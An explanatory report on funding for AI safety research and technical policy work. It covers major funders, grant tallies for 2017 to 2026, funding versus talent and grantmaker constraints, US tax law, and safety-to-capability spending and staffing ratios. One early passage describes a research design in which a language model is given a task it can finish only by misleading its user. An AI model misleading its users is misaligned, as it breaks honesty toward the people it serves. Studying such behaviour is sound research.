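# Funding for AI safety research and technical policy work, and whether the field is underfunded

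## Who pays for AI safety research, and what "funding constrained" means

AI safety research is research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It covers technical work on the systems themselves and research on the rules that governments might set for them. Philanthropists, AI companies and governments pay for it, and people in the field have long disputed whether it is short of money or short of people and projects worth funding. The amounts have changed so fast that a claim about scarcity means little without its date. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million in 2017, while a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity that depends mainly on Coefficient Giving for its own budget, and it had the 2025 figure privately from the funder.)

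### What the field includes

Technical safety research studies how AI systems go wrong and how to build safer ones. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) included "sophisticated misbehavior" in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in its *Request for Proposals* for this research. A project on this topic might give a model a task it can finish only by misleading its user, then measure how often the model misleads them.

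Technical policy work is technical research and engineering that helps governments, auditors or courts set and enforce rules for AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) calls it technical AI governance. For example, a government that restricts exports of AI chips needs some way to check where a chip is after the sale, and the paper lists verifying chip location as an open problem. The paper distinguishes this work from AI safety research because it does not aim directly at making AI systems safer, but Coefficient Giving invites proposals for it as a way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A total for "AI safety funding" may therefore include or exclude this work, depending on who compiled it.

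Policy researchers study which rules would be best. They might compare requiring developers to register their largest models with requiring them to disclose test results, then draft the better option in enough detail for a ministry to use. Advocates try to persuade legislators or the public to adopt a policy. 80,000 Hours gives the American example of a philanthropically backed campaign that stopped a moratorium on state-level AI regulation.

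### The three kinds of payer

80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving accounted for well over half of philanthropic funding through 2024. Most of the money it directs comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India, they give largely through their foundation, Good Ventures, and donor-advised funds, and Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the grants.

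AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and outsiders have usually had to estimate the cost from head counts. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early tally, relied on conversations with researchers about how they spent their time and assumed that each researcher cost the company about $300,000.

Governments pay for AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and advise on policy. These institutes had to find hundreds of people with the right technical background. 80,000 Hours reports that many came from nonprofits and had built their experience in grant-funded fellowships and research programmes. So philanthropic money has helped train staff whom governments now pay.

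In 2014 two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, did almost all the work and spent a total of $1.75 million. For 2016 AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations and about $6.6 million. Total spending had doubled in a year, but budgets for work on AI strategy had grown by only about 20%. Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. Tuna and Moskovitz first gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, about a decade ago, and in 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, nearly three times what AI Impacts forecast for the entire field that year. Both numbers can be right, because AI Impacts counted only the time that researchers at laboratories like OpenAI spent on safety, and counted money when an organisation spent it. By 2026 AI companies had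 become a source of philanthropic wealth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market late that year at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not promised that sum to AI safety specifically, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

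### Underfunded, funding constrained, talent constrained

A field is underfunded when it receives less money than would be best for society. It is funding constrained when good projects are ready to start but can't for lack of money. Anyone who says that AI safety is underfunded has to estimate how much good further work could do, including work that nobody has planned yet. Showing that the field is funding constrained only requires finding good projects that donors turned down because the money ran out.

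A field is talent constrained when money is available but too few people can do, lead or supervise the work. EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, just enough for its current costs, and has had to turn away several good applicants. More money would immediately help the second organisation but do little for the first.

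Raising pay to address a lack of talent can cost more than it appears to. In an article on common confusions about talent gaps, 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that offers 10% more pay to attract one more person. If it has to give everyone the same raise for fairness, the new employee in effect costs about double the old average salary. 80,000 Hours also argues that "talent" is too vague a word, since organisations usually lack some specific skill, and that an organisation can be short of both money and people, or of neither. For example, it may have plenty of both but too few managers.

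People also disagree about what "talent constrained" means. 80,000 Hours has sometimes defined an organisation as talent constrained if a person who could take an important job there would typically help it more by doing so than by earning money elsewhere and donating. A reader objected that this definition works badly when the best candidates could not earn much elsewhere, because the organisation might then count as talent constrained even if it had many good applicants. The reader proposed a simpler test, which is whether the organisation fails to find the people it needs despite offering competitive pay. Survey answers about "talent constraints" can differ simply because respondents use different definitions.

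### Twenty proposals

Suppose a field produces twenty proposals in a year, each of which would cost $1 million. Twelve of them meet the funding bar, which is the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. How many of those twelve receive grants depends on how much money the funder has and how many proposals its staff can assess.

| Case | Money available | Proposals assessed | Grants made | Money left over | Good proposals without a grant | Constraint |
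|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | $8 million | 20 | 8 | none | 4 | Funding |
| (b) | $20 million | 10 | about 6 | about $14 million | about 6 | Grantmakers |
| (c) | $20 million | 20 | 12 | $8 million | none | Talent |

In case (a), another $4 million would pay for four more good projects, and any donor can solve the problem by giving the money. A funder's marginal grant is the next one it would make if it had slightly more money, and in this case that grant is a good one.

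People call case (b) "grantmaker constrained" because there is money and there are good proposals, but too few people can find and assess them. If staff pick ten proposals at random, six will clear the bar on average. A further donation would only add to the idle $14 million. One more employee with time for five proposals would, on average, get another $3 million to good projects.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. He was advertising jobs, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers, but he was also describing his own organisation's accounts and had little to gain by making up unspent money.

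In case (c) the funder has assessed everything, paid for everything good and still has $8 million. That leftover money doesn't show whether the field has enough. Suppose that ten more projects, each costing $1 million and each as valuable as the twelve, would be possible if someone capable of running them came forward. The best level of spending would then be $22 million, and the field, which spends $12 million, would be underfunded by $10 million even though the funder has money left. If no such projects exist, the field has enough. Muehlhauser's account partly fits case (c) too. He lists work for which Coefficient Giving had received no good applications, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for verifying agreements, and says that its staff now look for founders to start such projects.

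Funders rarely fit one row of the table. In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked how this could be so if Coefficient Giving had money it could not spend. He pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of research. Muehlhauser replied that a well-run group can still have a gap in its budget for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, and money from those donors is scarcer. Its extra work may do some good but still fall below the bar for funding. Or it may be waiting for staff to look at its request. The last reason is grantmaker constraint, but the first is a shortage of money from a particular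 kind of donor, which hiring at Coefficient Giving would not fix. Alexander's objection therefore partly holds, because a field can be funding constrained in some places even when it has billions of dollars in others.

Funders also choose where to set the bar. A funder that expects better opportunities next year, or in another cause, will set it higher and fund fewer proposals. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, published invented but representative applications to show donors which kinds of project it would support at different levels of fundraising. With more money, it would lower its bar and fund weaker projects. Coefficient Giving's bar for its work on global health and wellbeing is that each dollar should do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that bar to AI safety. 80,000 Hours thinks it reasonable to assume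 that the AI grants are not much less valuable, since otherwise Coefficient Giving would not make them, but it infers this from the funder's aims, and no one has measured it.

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can spend in a year before the value of each extra dollar falls steeply. Doubling the funder's budget to $40 million would not produce twice as many good proposals by December. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of documents on hiring, reports a steady supply of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior ones who could supervise them. Muehlhauser describes the same limit among grantmakers. His team can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. Funders can pay to train supervisors, who take years to gain experience. A sudden increase in funding can therefore exceed a field's absorptive capacity even if the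 field needs much more money in the long run.

This is why claims about the field's main constraint have become outdated. *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, written when Coefficient Giving was still called the Open Philanthropy Project, said large funders probably had more money for promising projects than existing organisations could use, which is case (c). By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was asking the public for money to cover its next six months of grants, and in 2026 the largest funder said its main shortage was staff.

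### Legal forms in the United States

Many of the field's funders are American, and US tax law treats research and advocacy differently. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may do only a limited amount of lobbying (trying to influence legislation) and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby freely for its cause, but its donors get no charitable deduction. A political action committee raises money to spend on elections.

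Private foundations, which usually hold the money of one family or company, are 501(c)(3) organisations under tighter rules. The IRS, the US tax authority, taxes their spending on lobbying and political campaigns, with an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), the tax on lobbying covers both direct appeals to legislators and "grass roots" appeals, which ask the public to press legislators. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, foundations are also taxed on some grants to individuals, and on grants to many organisations that are not public charities, unless they meet extra conditions.

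A foundation such as Good Ventures can thus pay for a neutral study of a bill, but would owe tax if it paid for a campaign to pass the bill. These rules do not apply to its founders' personal money. In late 2025 Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, on top of about $10 billion in the foundation, and reported that the couple's efforts to shape the work of AI companies extend to policy advocacy "and even lobbying". Some newer sources of money exclude such work by choice. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and has said that the fund will not support lobbying or political giving.

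### Kinds of evidence

Most of the available evidence bears on only part of the dispute. A complete list of grants would show how much donors spend, but not whether that is too little. A survey in which employers report too few candidates points to case (c), but cannot show whether the field is underfunded.

| Evidence | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Counts of grants | How much do donors give, and for what kinds of work? |
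| Comparisons with spending on AI development | How large is spending on safety beside spending on more capable AI? |
| Economic models | How much would it be best for society to spend, and when? |
| Funders' records and open calls | What would the next dollar buy? |
| Surveys and interviews | Do employers and grantmakers report a lack of money or of people? |
| Sudden changes in funding | What stops when money disappears, and how fast can the field use a large new sum? |
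| Government budgets | How much do states pay for AI testing and standards? |
| Case reports from organisations | Which projects fail to find a donor, and for what reason? |

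## Counts of grants: how much money the field receives

The most direct way to measure the field is to add up the grants that funders publish. For 2023, the three main grant funds total about $80 million: about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. This total depends partly on judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $6.67 million that year for several kinds of catastrophic risk, and the $4.3 million figure assumes that about two thirds of it went to AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also given that fund $3.1 million, which is counted twice unless it is subtracted.

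AI companies' own safety teams do not appear in any list of grants. One way to estimate their cost for 2023 is to guess how many safety researchers worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture (between 5 and 40 at each), then double their salaries to cover taxes, offices and computing. This gives about $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The doubling is a rough compromise, since total spending was 1.6 times the wage bill at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The total for 2023 comes to around $145 million when it includes the company teams, academic grants, individual donors and two $10 million programmes that AI companies announced late in the year.

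### Thirteen funders in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people post projects publicly for donors to fund, and it is one of the funders on its own list. The copy of 1 November 2026 lists thirteen funders, with amounts that add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
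|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Muehlhauser's post; covers catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | Plan in a job advertisement |
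| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | $11 million | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
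| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10 million | Pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Money left by the Long-Term Future Fund |

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, so most of the money in its row came from other people who gave on its recommendation. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, and takes none from the major AI companies. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded in 2023, fills urgent gaps and has about one staff member. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for academic research. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026,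 lets several donors share a panel of part-time evaluators. The GTR fund is the project of German technology investor Jan Beckers. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund when that closed in August 2026.

BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, has made far more grants than anyone else on the list. By 1 November it had made 1,276, averaging about $7,200. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant to a single organisation, Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes this as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, and traces part of Resolution back to Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four people using Manifund. The $160 million equals 28% of the total in the 2025 column. A total for one year therefore depends heavily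 on when the biggest grants fall, and on whether the compiler counts a multi-year grant entirely in the year of the award or spreads it out.

### How firm the 2026 total is

An August copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* already gave a total of about $1.8 billion for 2026. The total hardly changed over the next three months because errors in the figures for individual funders happened to cancel out. Longview's figure fell from $350 million to $200 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rose from $30 million to $64 million and Lightcone Commons' rose from $20 million to $45 million. The August copy also omitted Astralis, which was later listed at $100 million.

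Longview's row shows how rough the method can be. In August, Manifund estimated the full-year figure by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which had gone up from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. By November, Manifund had switched to a $200 million target from Longview's hiring materials. Longview has since taken that page down and no longer states a target on its site. The newer figure is not obviously better. If the running total was right and most of the money went to AI, Longview had directed nearly $180 million by June and would probably pass $200 million for the year.

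In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund used this figure to estimate a total of $250 million for the year, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Manifund also cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes, including life sciences, and had paid out nearly $200 million. Even if all the money paid out by then had gone to AI resilience, the total would have been below $250 million with three months left in the year.

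Coefficient Giving's $1 billion makes up more than half of the total. It is allocated to catastrophic risks in general, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI. Manifund counts two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across catastrophic risks. By the autumn, the funds' public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026. Those lists leave out the grant to Resolution, a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If all three date from 2026, the grants that outsiders can identify come to about $527 million.

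A similar check on the other rows finds $63 million in recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $9 million from BlueDot and $7 million from Manifund. These bring the total to a little over $600 million, about a third of the $1.85 billion. The figure for grants already made is certainly higher, since Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund publish little about individual grants and Astralis said in August that it had already "mobilized" more than $60 million. But most of the 2026 total is still money that funders have said they will give or that Manifund expects them to give.

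Funders don't always carry out such plans. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign of the money, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $64.58 million in recommended grants at the end of September but had cut the total to $63.13 million by mid-October, partly because it withdrew its support for one researcher over his public statements.

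The opposite mistake is to treat money an organisation has received as money the field has spent. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, but its eight grants in 2025 totalled $7.08 million. The pledges by Anthropic's founders raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Manifund's thirteen rows include neither the institute nor the pledges.

### Double counting

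Some of the money in the table appears in two rows. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it had about $3.7 million left. It sent most of this through the first round of Lightcone Commons and used the rest to start the Transformative AI Fund, so the $4 million in the last row largely repeats money in the Lightcone Commons row. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's website. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, to cover three years, and may now be giving some of it out as small grants. If so, that money appears under Coefficient Giving in 2025 and again under BlueDot in 2026, and adding the two years together counts it twice.

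Manifund says that overlaps like these should not change the overall picture, and the amounts are small enough to support that. If all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient Giving, these three overlaps would total about $17 million. Dustin Moskovitz is also putting $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million into Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion included those gifts too, the overlap would reach about $50 million, less than 3% of the total.

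Double counting becomes a bigger problem when a compiler mixes funders' reports with recipients' reports. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that the nonprofit had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. FAR.AI does technical safety research and helps bring new people into the field. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

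If, hypothetically, $15 million of FAR.AI's $30 million came from Coefficient Giving, a list built from funders' records would show $15 million under Coefficient Giving, and a list built from recipients' announcements would show $30 million under FAR.AI. Someone who merged the lists without matching the entries would conclude that FAR.AI had received $45 million. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is a research centre that itself relies on grants. If it paid its share out of a grant from one of the large funders, the same money would appear under a third name.

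Differences in dates make grants harder to match. A funder may record a three-year grant in the month of the award, while the recipient announces it the following January, as FAR.AI did, and spends it until 2028. The amounts may also differ if one side reports a commitment and the other the first payment.

### Grants that the lists leave out

Outsiders often rely on Coefficient Giving's public database, which lags behind the funder's actual giving. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of grants connected to the effective altruism movement, thought the database might be missing as much as half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Many of those grants have since appeared. The 2025 figure can also fall, because Coefficient Giving changes the dates or categories of old grants. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for its fund for opportunities across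 catastrophic risks fell from $97 million to $85 million.

Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Its public list for the AI fund shows only $324 million for that year, even though that fund also pays for policy work.

Smaller funders' public records also have gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund published its grants for years, but its public database lacks about 123 of them, worth $4.9 million, or roughly a seventh of all the money it has given. Other funders keep grants private on purpose. Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds only to their donors so that the funds can support confidential projects, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

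Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have begun to invest in for-profit companies that work on AI and biosecurity. A count of grants to AI safety organisations would also miss these investments, which the two funders expect to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. To avoid a financial interest in companies that their policy grants might affect, they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity. The shares would then be counted as giving to global health.

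Coefficient Giving's estimate of the field's funding is higher than the public lists suggest. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to address climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Manifund's rows total about the same for 2025, although Longview, for one, more than doubled its giving between the two years. Unpublished grants and a broader definition of "security" could each explain part of the difference.

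### Twenty years of grants in one database

Manifund's *Trace* database is meant to cover all AI safety funding. It combines funders' lists, American tax filings, recipients' announcements and records from the UK's AI Security Institute. By 1 November 2026 it had recorded $3.5 billion in funding since 2007, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. This total covers almost two decades, so it cannot be compared with a figure for one year. The total was $2.8 billion when the database opened in August. Some of the increase must be new giving, and some is probably older money that Manifund had not yet found.

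The yearly figures add up to between $2.0 billion and $2.4 billion, more than $1 billion short of $3.5 billion. Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety by the end of 2023, and the three next largest funds had given about $95 million between them. The rest of the total comes from Coefficient Giving's implied figure for 2024, Manifund's figures for 2025 and the $600 million that outsiders can identify for 2026.

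Part of the difference must come from the hundreds of smaller funders in Trace. Part may come from its estimates, because Manifund enters its own guesses for funders that do not report their donations. Trace lists a total of $47 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but individual grants account for only 9% of it. Trace puts that fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while the forecast in Manifund's bulletin is $40 million. AI software assigns most of the labels that determine whether a grant counts as AI safety, and Manifund warns that these may be wrong. A few mistakes with large entries would be enough to explain the gap. The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency gift and the OpenAI Foundation's commitments for all causes, which Inside Philanthropy put at $815 million, would together add almost $1.5 billion if Trace counted them in full. Anyone can download the records from Manifund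 to check.

### What counts as safety

A strict count would include only money aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. Leaving out Coefficient Giving's fund for opportunities across catastrophic risks would reduce Manifund's 2025 total from $566 million to $481 million, but that would exclude too much, because some of the fund's grants concern AI. Several other rows also include money for other causes. Macroscopic's $100 million for 2026 has to cover animal welfare as well as AI, and some of BlueDot's grants are for biosecurity. Manifold Markets, a website for betting on future events, says it will get $275,000 from the first round of Lightcone Commons.

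Academic research is the hardest part to classify. Counting only academics with ties to effective altruism gives a university contribution to AI safety of about $220,000 in 2023. Including related research that other academics do for their own reasons, such as work on making AI systems more transparent or robust, could raise the figure to as much as $64 million. How much of this research to count depends on whether one thinks it reduces catastrophic risk or mostly makes products more reliable.

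The OpenAI Foundation's money is hard to count for a similar reason. Its AI resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Without a published list of grants, outsiders can't tell how much of the $250 million would meet a strict definition. If none of it did, Manifund's total for 2026 would drop to $1.6 billion.

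Counting non-cash contributions raises the total again. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing time, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. At that valuation it would add $50 million a year, more than most of the funders in the table expect to give. Manifund mentions it but leaves it out of the count. The widest definition would also include foundations that fund work on AI and employment, education or democracy. Many people would call these problems AI safety in everyday speech, but a tally that includes those grants is a poor measure of how much money is available for research on catastrophic risks.

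### The largest funder's share

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026, according to Manifund's figures. Its share of the three main funds in 2023 was about 57%. The fall in 2026 depends on forecasts of what other funders will give. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 share would be 62%. If instead a fifth of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion went to other catastrophic risks, the share would be 48%. At any of these shares, Coefficient Giving would still be several times larger than the next funder.

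Counting organisations also makes the field look less concentrated than it is, because the same donors fund several of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on Jaan Tallinn alone until its 2026 round, in which Moskovitz is paying for 46% of the grants. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. A research group with one grant from Coefficient Giving and another from the Survival and Flourishing Fund may seem to have two independent funders, when most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife.

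### The claim that the field is rich

Critics of the field cite its total funding as evidence that it is large and well financed. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose backers included Moskovitz and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the think tanks and nonprofits that warn of disaster from AI.

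The amount is plausible as a total over many years, but it is nearly twice what Manifund counted for 2025 alone. The critics are also right that a small number of people supply most of the money.

The total is much weaker evidence that these donors manufactured the public's distrust, because most of the identifiable spending pays for other things. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 went to technical safety, security and building up the field. The grants to Resolution and Redwood Research fund research organisations, and BlueDot's grants mostly help people change careers or try out a project.

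Some of the money does pay for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute runs a programme for people who make online content about AI safety, and its 2025 grants included $1 million for HITRECORD, an entertainment company. Coefficient Giving's field-building grants can cover media projects. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include efforts to restrict AI through speed limits and liability laws. To test Sacks's claim, someone would have to separate grants like these from the rest and add them up. Trace's automatic labels are not reliable enough for this, so they would have to read the descriptions of thousands of grants.

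## Comparisons with spending on AI development

Most people who call AI safety underfunded compare what the world spends on it with what companies spend on building AI. Published estimates put spending on building AI at between 100 and 10,000 times spending on safety. *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, a 2017 answer to a sceptic, gives the lowest figure. It argues that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because standing up is part of what a bridge is for, and that it would be strange to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure that the result does what it should.

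*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* gives a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and puts worldwide safety funding at $100 million to $200 million. The change from 100 to 1,000 doesn't necessarily mean that safety fell behind, because the lower ratio looks like an underestimate. AI Impacts counted $6.6 million of safety spending in 2016, so a ratio of 100 would put worldwide spending on AI research that year at about $660 million, which is surely too low.

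### The source of "1 to 10,000"

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* makes the most extreme comparison, between more than $100 billion that companies spend on building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) and about $10 million a year spent on safety research. It credits the comparison to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, but gives no date or quotation.

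The wiki's $10 million figure for "philanthropic" funding is far too low, since the three main grant funds gave about $80 million in 2023. The figure also leaves out government funding, although the same page lists more than $160 million of government investment. The wiki estimates total safety funding at $150 million to $400 million a year. Using that estimate and the same $100 billion, the ratio would be between 250 and 670 to 1.

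In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell called for a research institute "of truly global scale and funding levels", and for companies that would build provably safe AI on a scale comparable to that of today's developers. So he thinks safety needs far more money, but he gave no ratio in the talk, and the figure of 10,000 should not be used as a current ratio for the whole field.

### A ratio for 2026

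Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Manifund expects philanthropists to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, so the four companies would spend about $390 for each philanthropic dollar. In 2025, when grants totaled $566 million, they spent about $720 for each philanthropic dollar.

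The apparent improvement depends on funders keeping their promises. If only the roughly $600 million of 2026 grants that outsiders can identify is counted, the ratio is about 1,200, which is worse than the year before. Amazon and Alphabet have also raised their spending plans since the $725 billion estimate.

Capital spending is a poor measure of AI development, though. It pays for data centres, chips and other equipment, much of which the four companies use to run services for customers, and it leaves out researchers' salaries. A better comparison would include only the money spent on making AI more capable. One AI company's accounts allow a rough adjustment. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, at least 73% of that company's spending on computing in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Applying 73% to the $725 billion reduces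 the ratio from 390 to about 290. In the paper's model, Gan assumes that a leading AI company uses half its computing for capability research, which would reduce the ratio to about 200.

Neither share comes from the four companies in the calculation, so these results only illustrate how sensitive the ratio is. The 73% figure weakens the common objection that most AI spending serves customers. Serving paying customers did not account for most of this developer's spending, though it may for a cloud provider like Amazon.

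The ratio also depends on the accounting period, because companies pay for equipment up front and then use it for years. If equipment lasts five years, the 2025 and 2026 purchases together cost about $227 billion a year, and the ratio falls to about 120, excluding the cost of older equipment.

### Safety staff

Counting people avoids some of these problems, because a safety researcher and a capability researcher cost roughly similar amounts. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked the main AI companies how many people they had working on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and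 xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000.

Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff, people who try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, participants in schemes that pay outsiders to find software flaws, and fellows on temporary contracts. But it may have missed some researchers, because many have vague job titles and say little about their work in public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but offered no alternatives. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai had found 119 people, said safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

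The objection is reasonable, but even if the true number of safety workers were three times as high, they would make up only about 10% of staff. Their share of research staff would be higher, since the 11,000 include people in sales, legal work and administration.

Other counts start from the organisations that work on AI safety. One from September 2025, which Longterm Wiki uses, includes about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Such figures depend heavily on definitions. The count lists 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, a third of the number Glass.ai found at Anthropic six months later. The 500 include an estimated 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI, so not all of them are researchers.

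The count also misses people who work on safety in ordinary university departments or at organisations that don't describe themselves as part of the field. Readers pointed to gaps in its coverage of China in particular. It also overcounts some groups. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Apart Research, a small nonprofit, appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

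According to Longterm Wiki, there are 50 to 100 times as many capability researchers as safety researchers. With 1,100 people in safety, that means 55,000 to 110,000 in capabilities. The wiki also cites 80,000 Hours' estimate that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI, including company and university researchers. If 3,000 people work on safety, the ratio falls to between 18 and 37.

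Growth rates are just as uncertain. The number of people at technical safety organisations grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, while the wiki's estimate for growth in capability research is 30% to 40%. OpenAI grew from 300 to 3,000 employees between 2021 and 2025, but much of that growth was in commercial jobs, so it overstates growth in research.

### Safety papers

Safety makes up a larger share of published AI research than of AI spending. Longterm Wiki puts safety's share of AI publications at 2% and counts about 45,000 safety-related papers from 2018 to 2023. The share is higher in more recent data from the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to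 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

Safety papers made up 8.3% of the conference papers counted, or one for every 11 other papers. By this measure alone, safety research seems to be doing much better than the funding figures suggest. However, the count misses much of the leading AI companies' capability research, which they keep secret, and the many safety results published in workshops, reports and blog posts.

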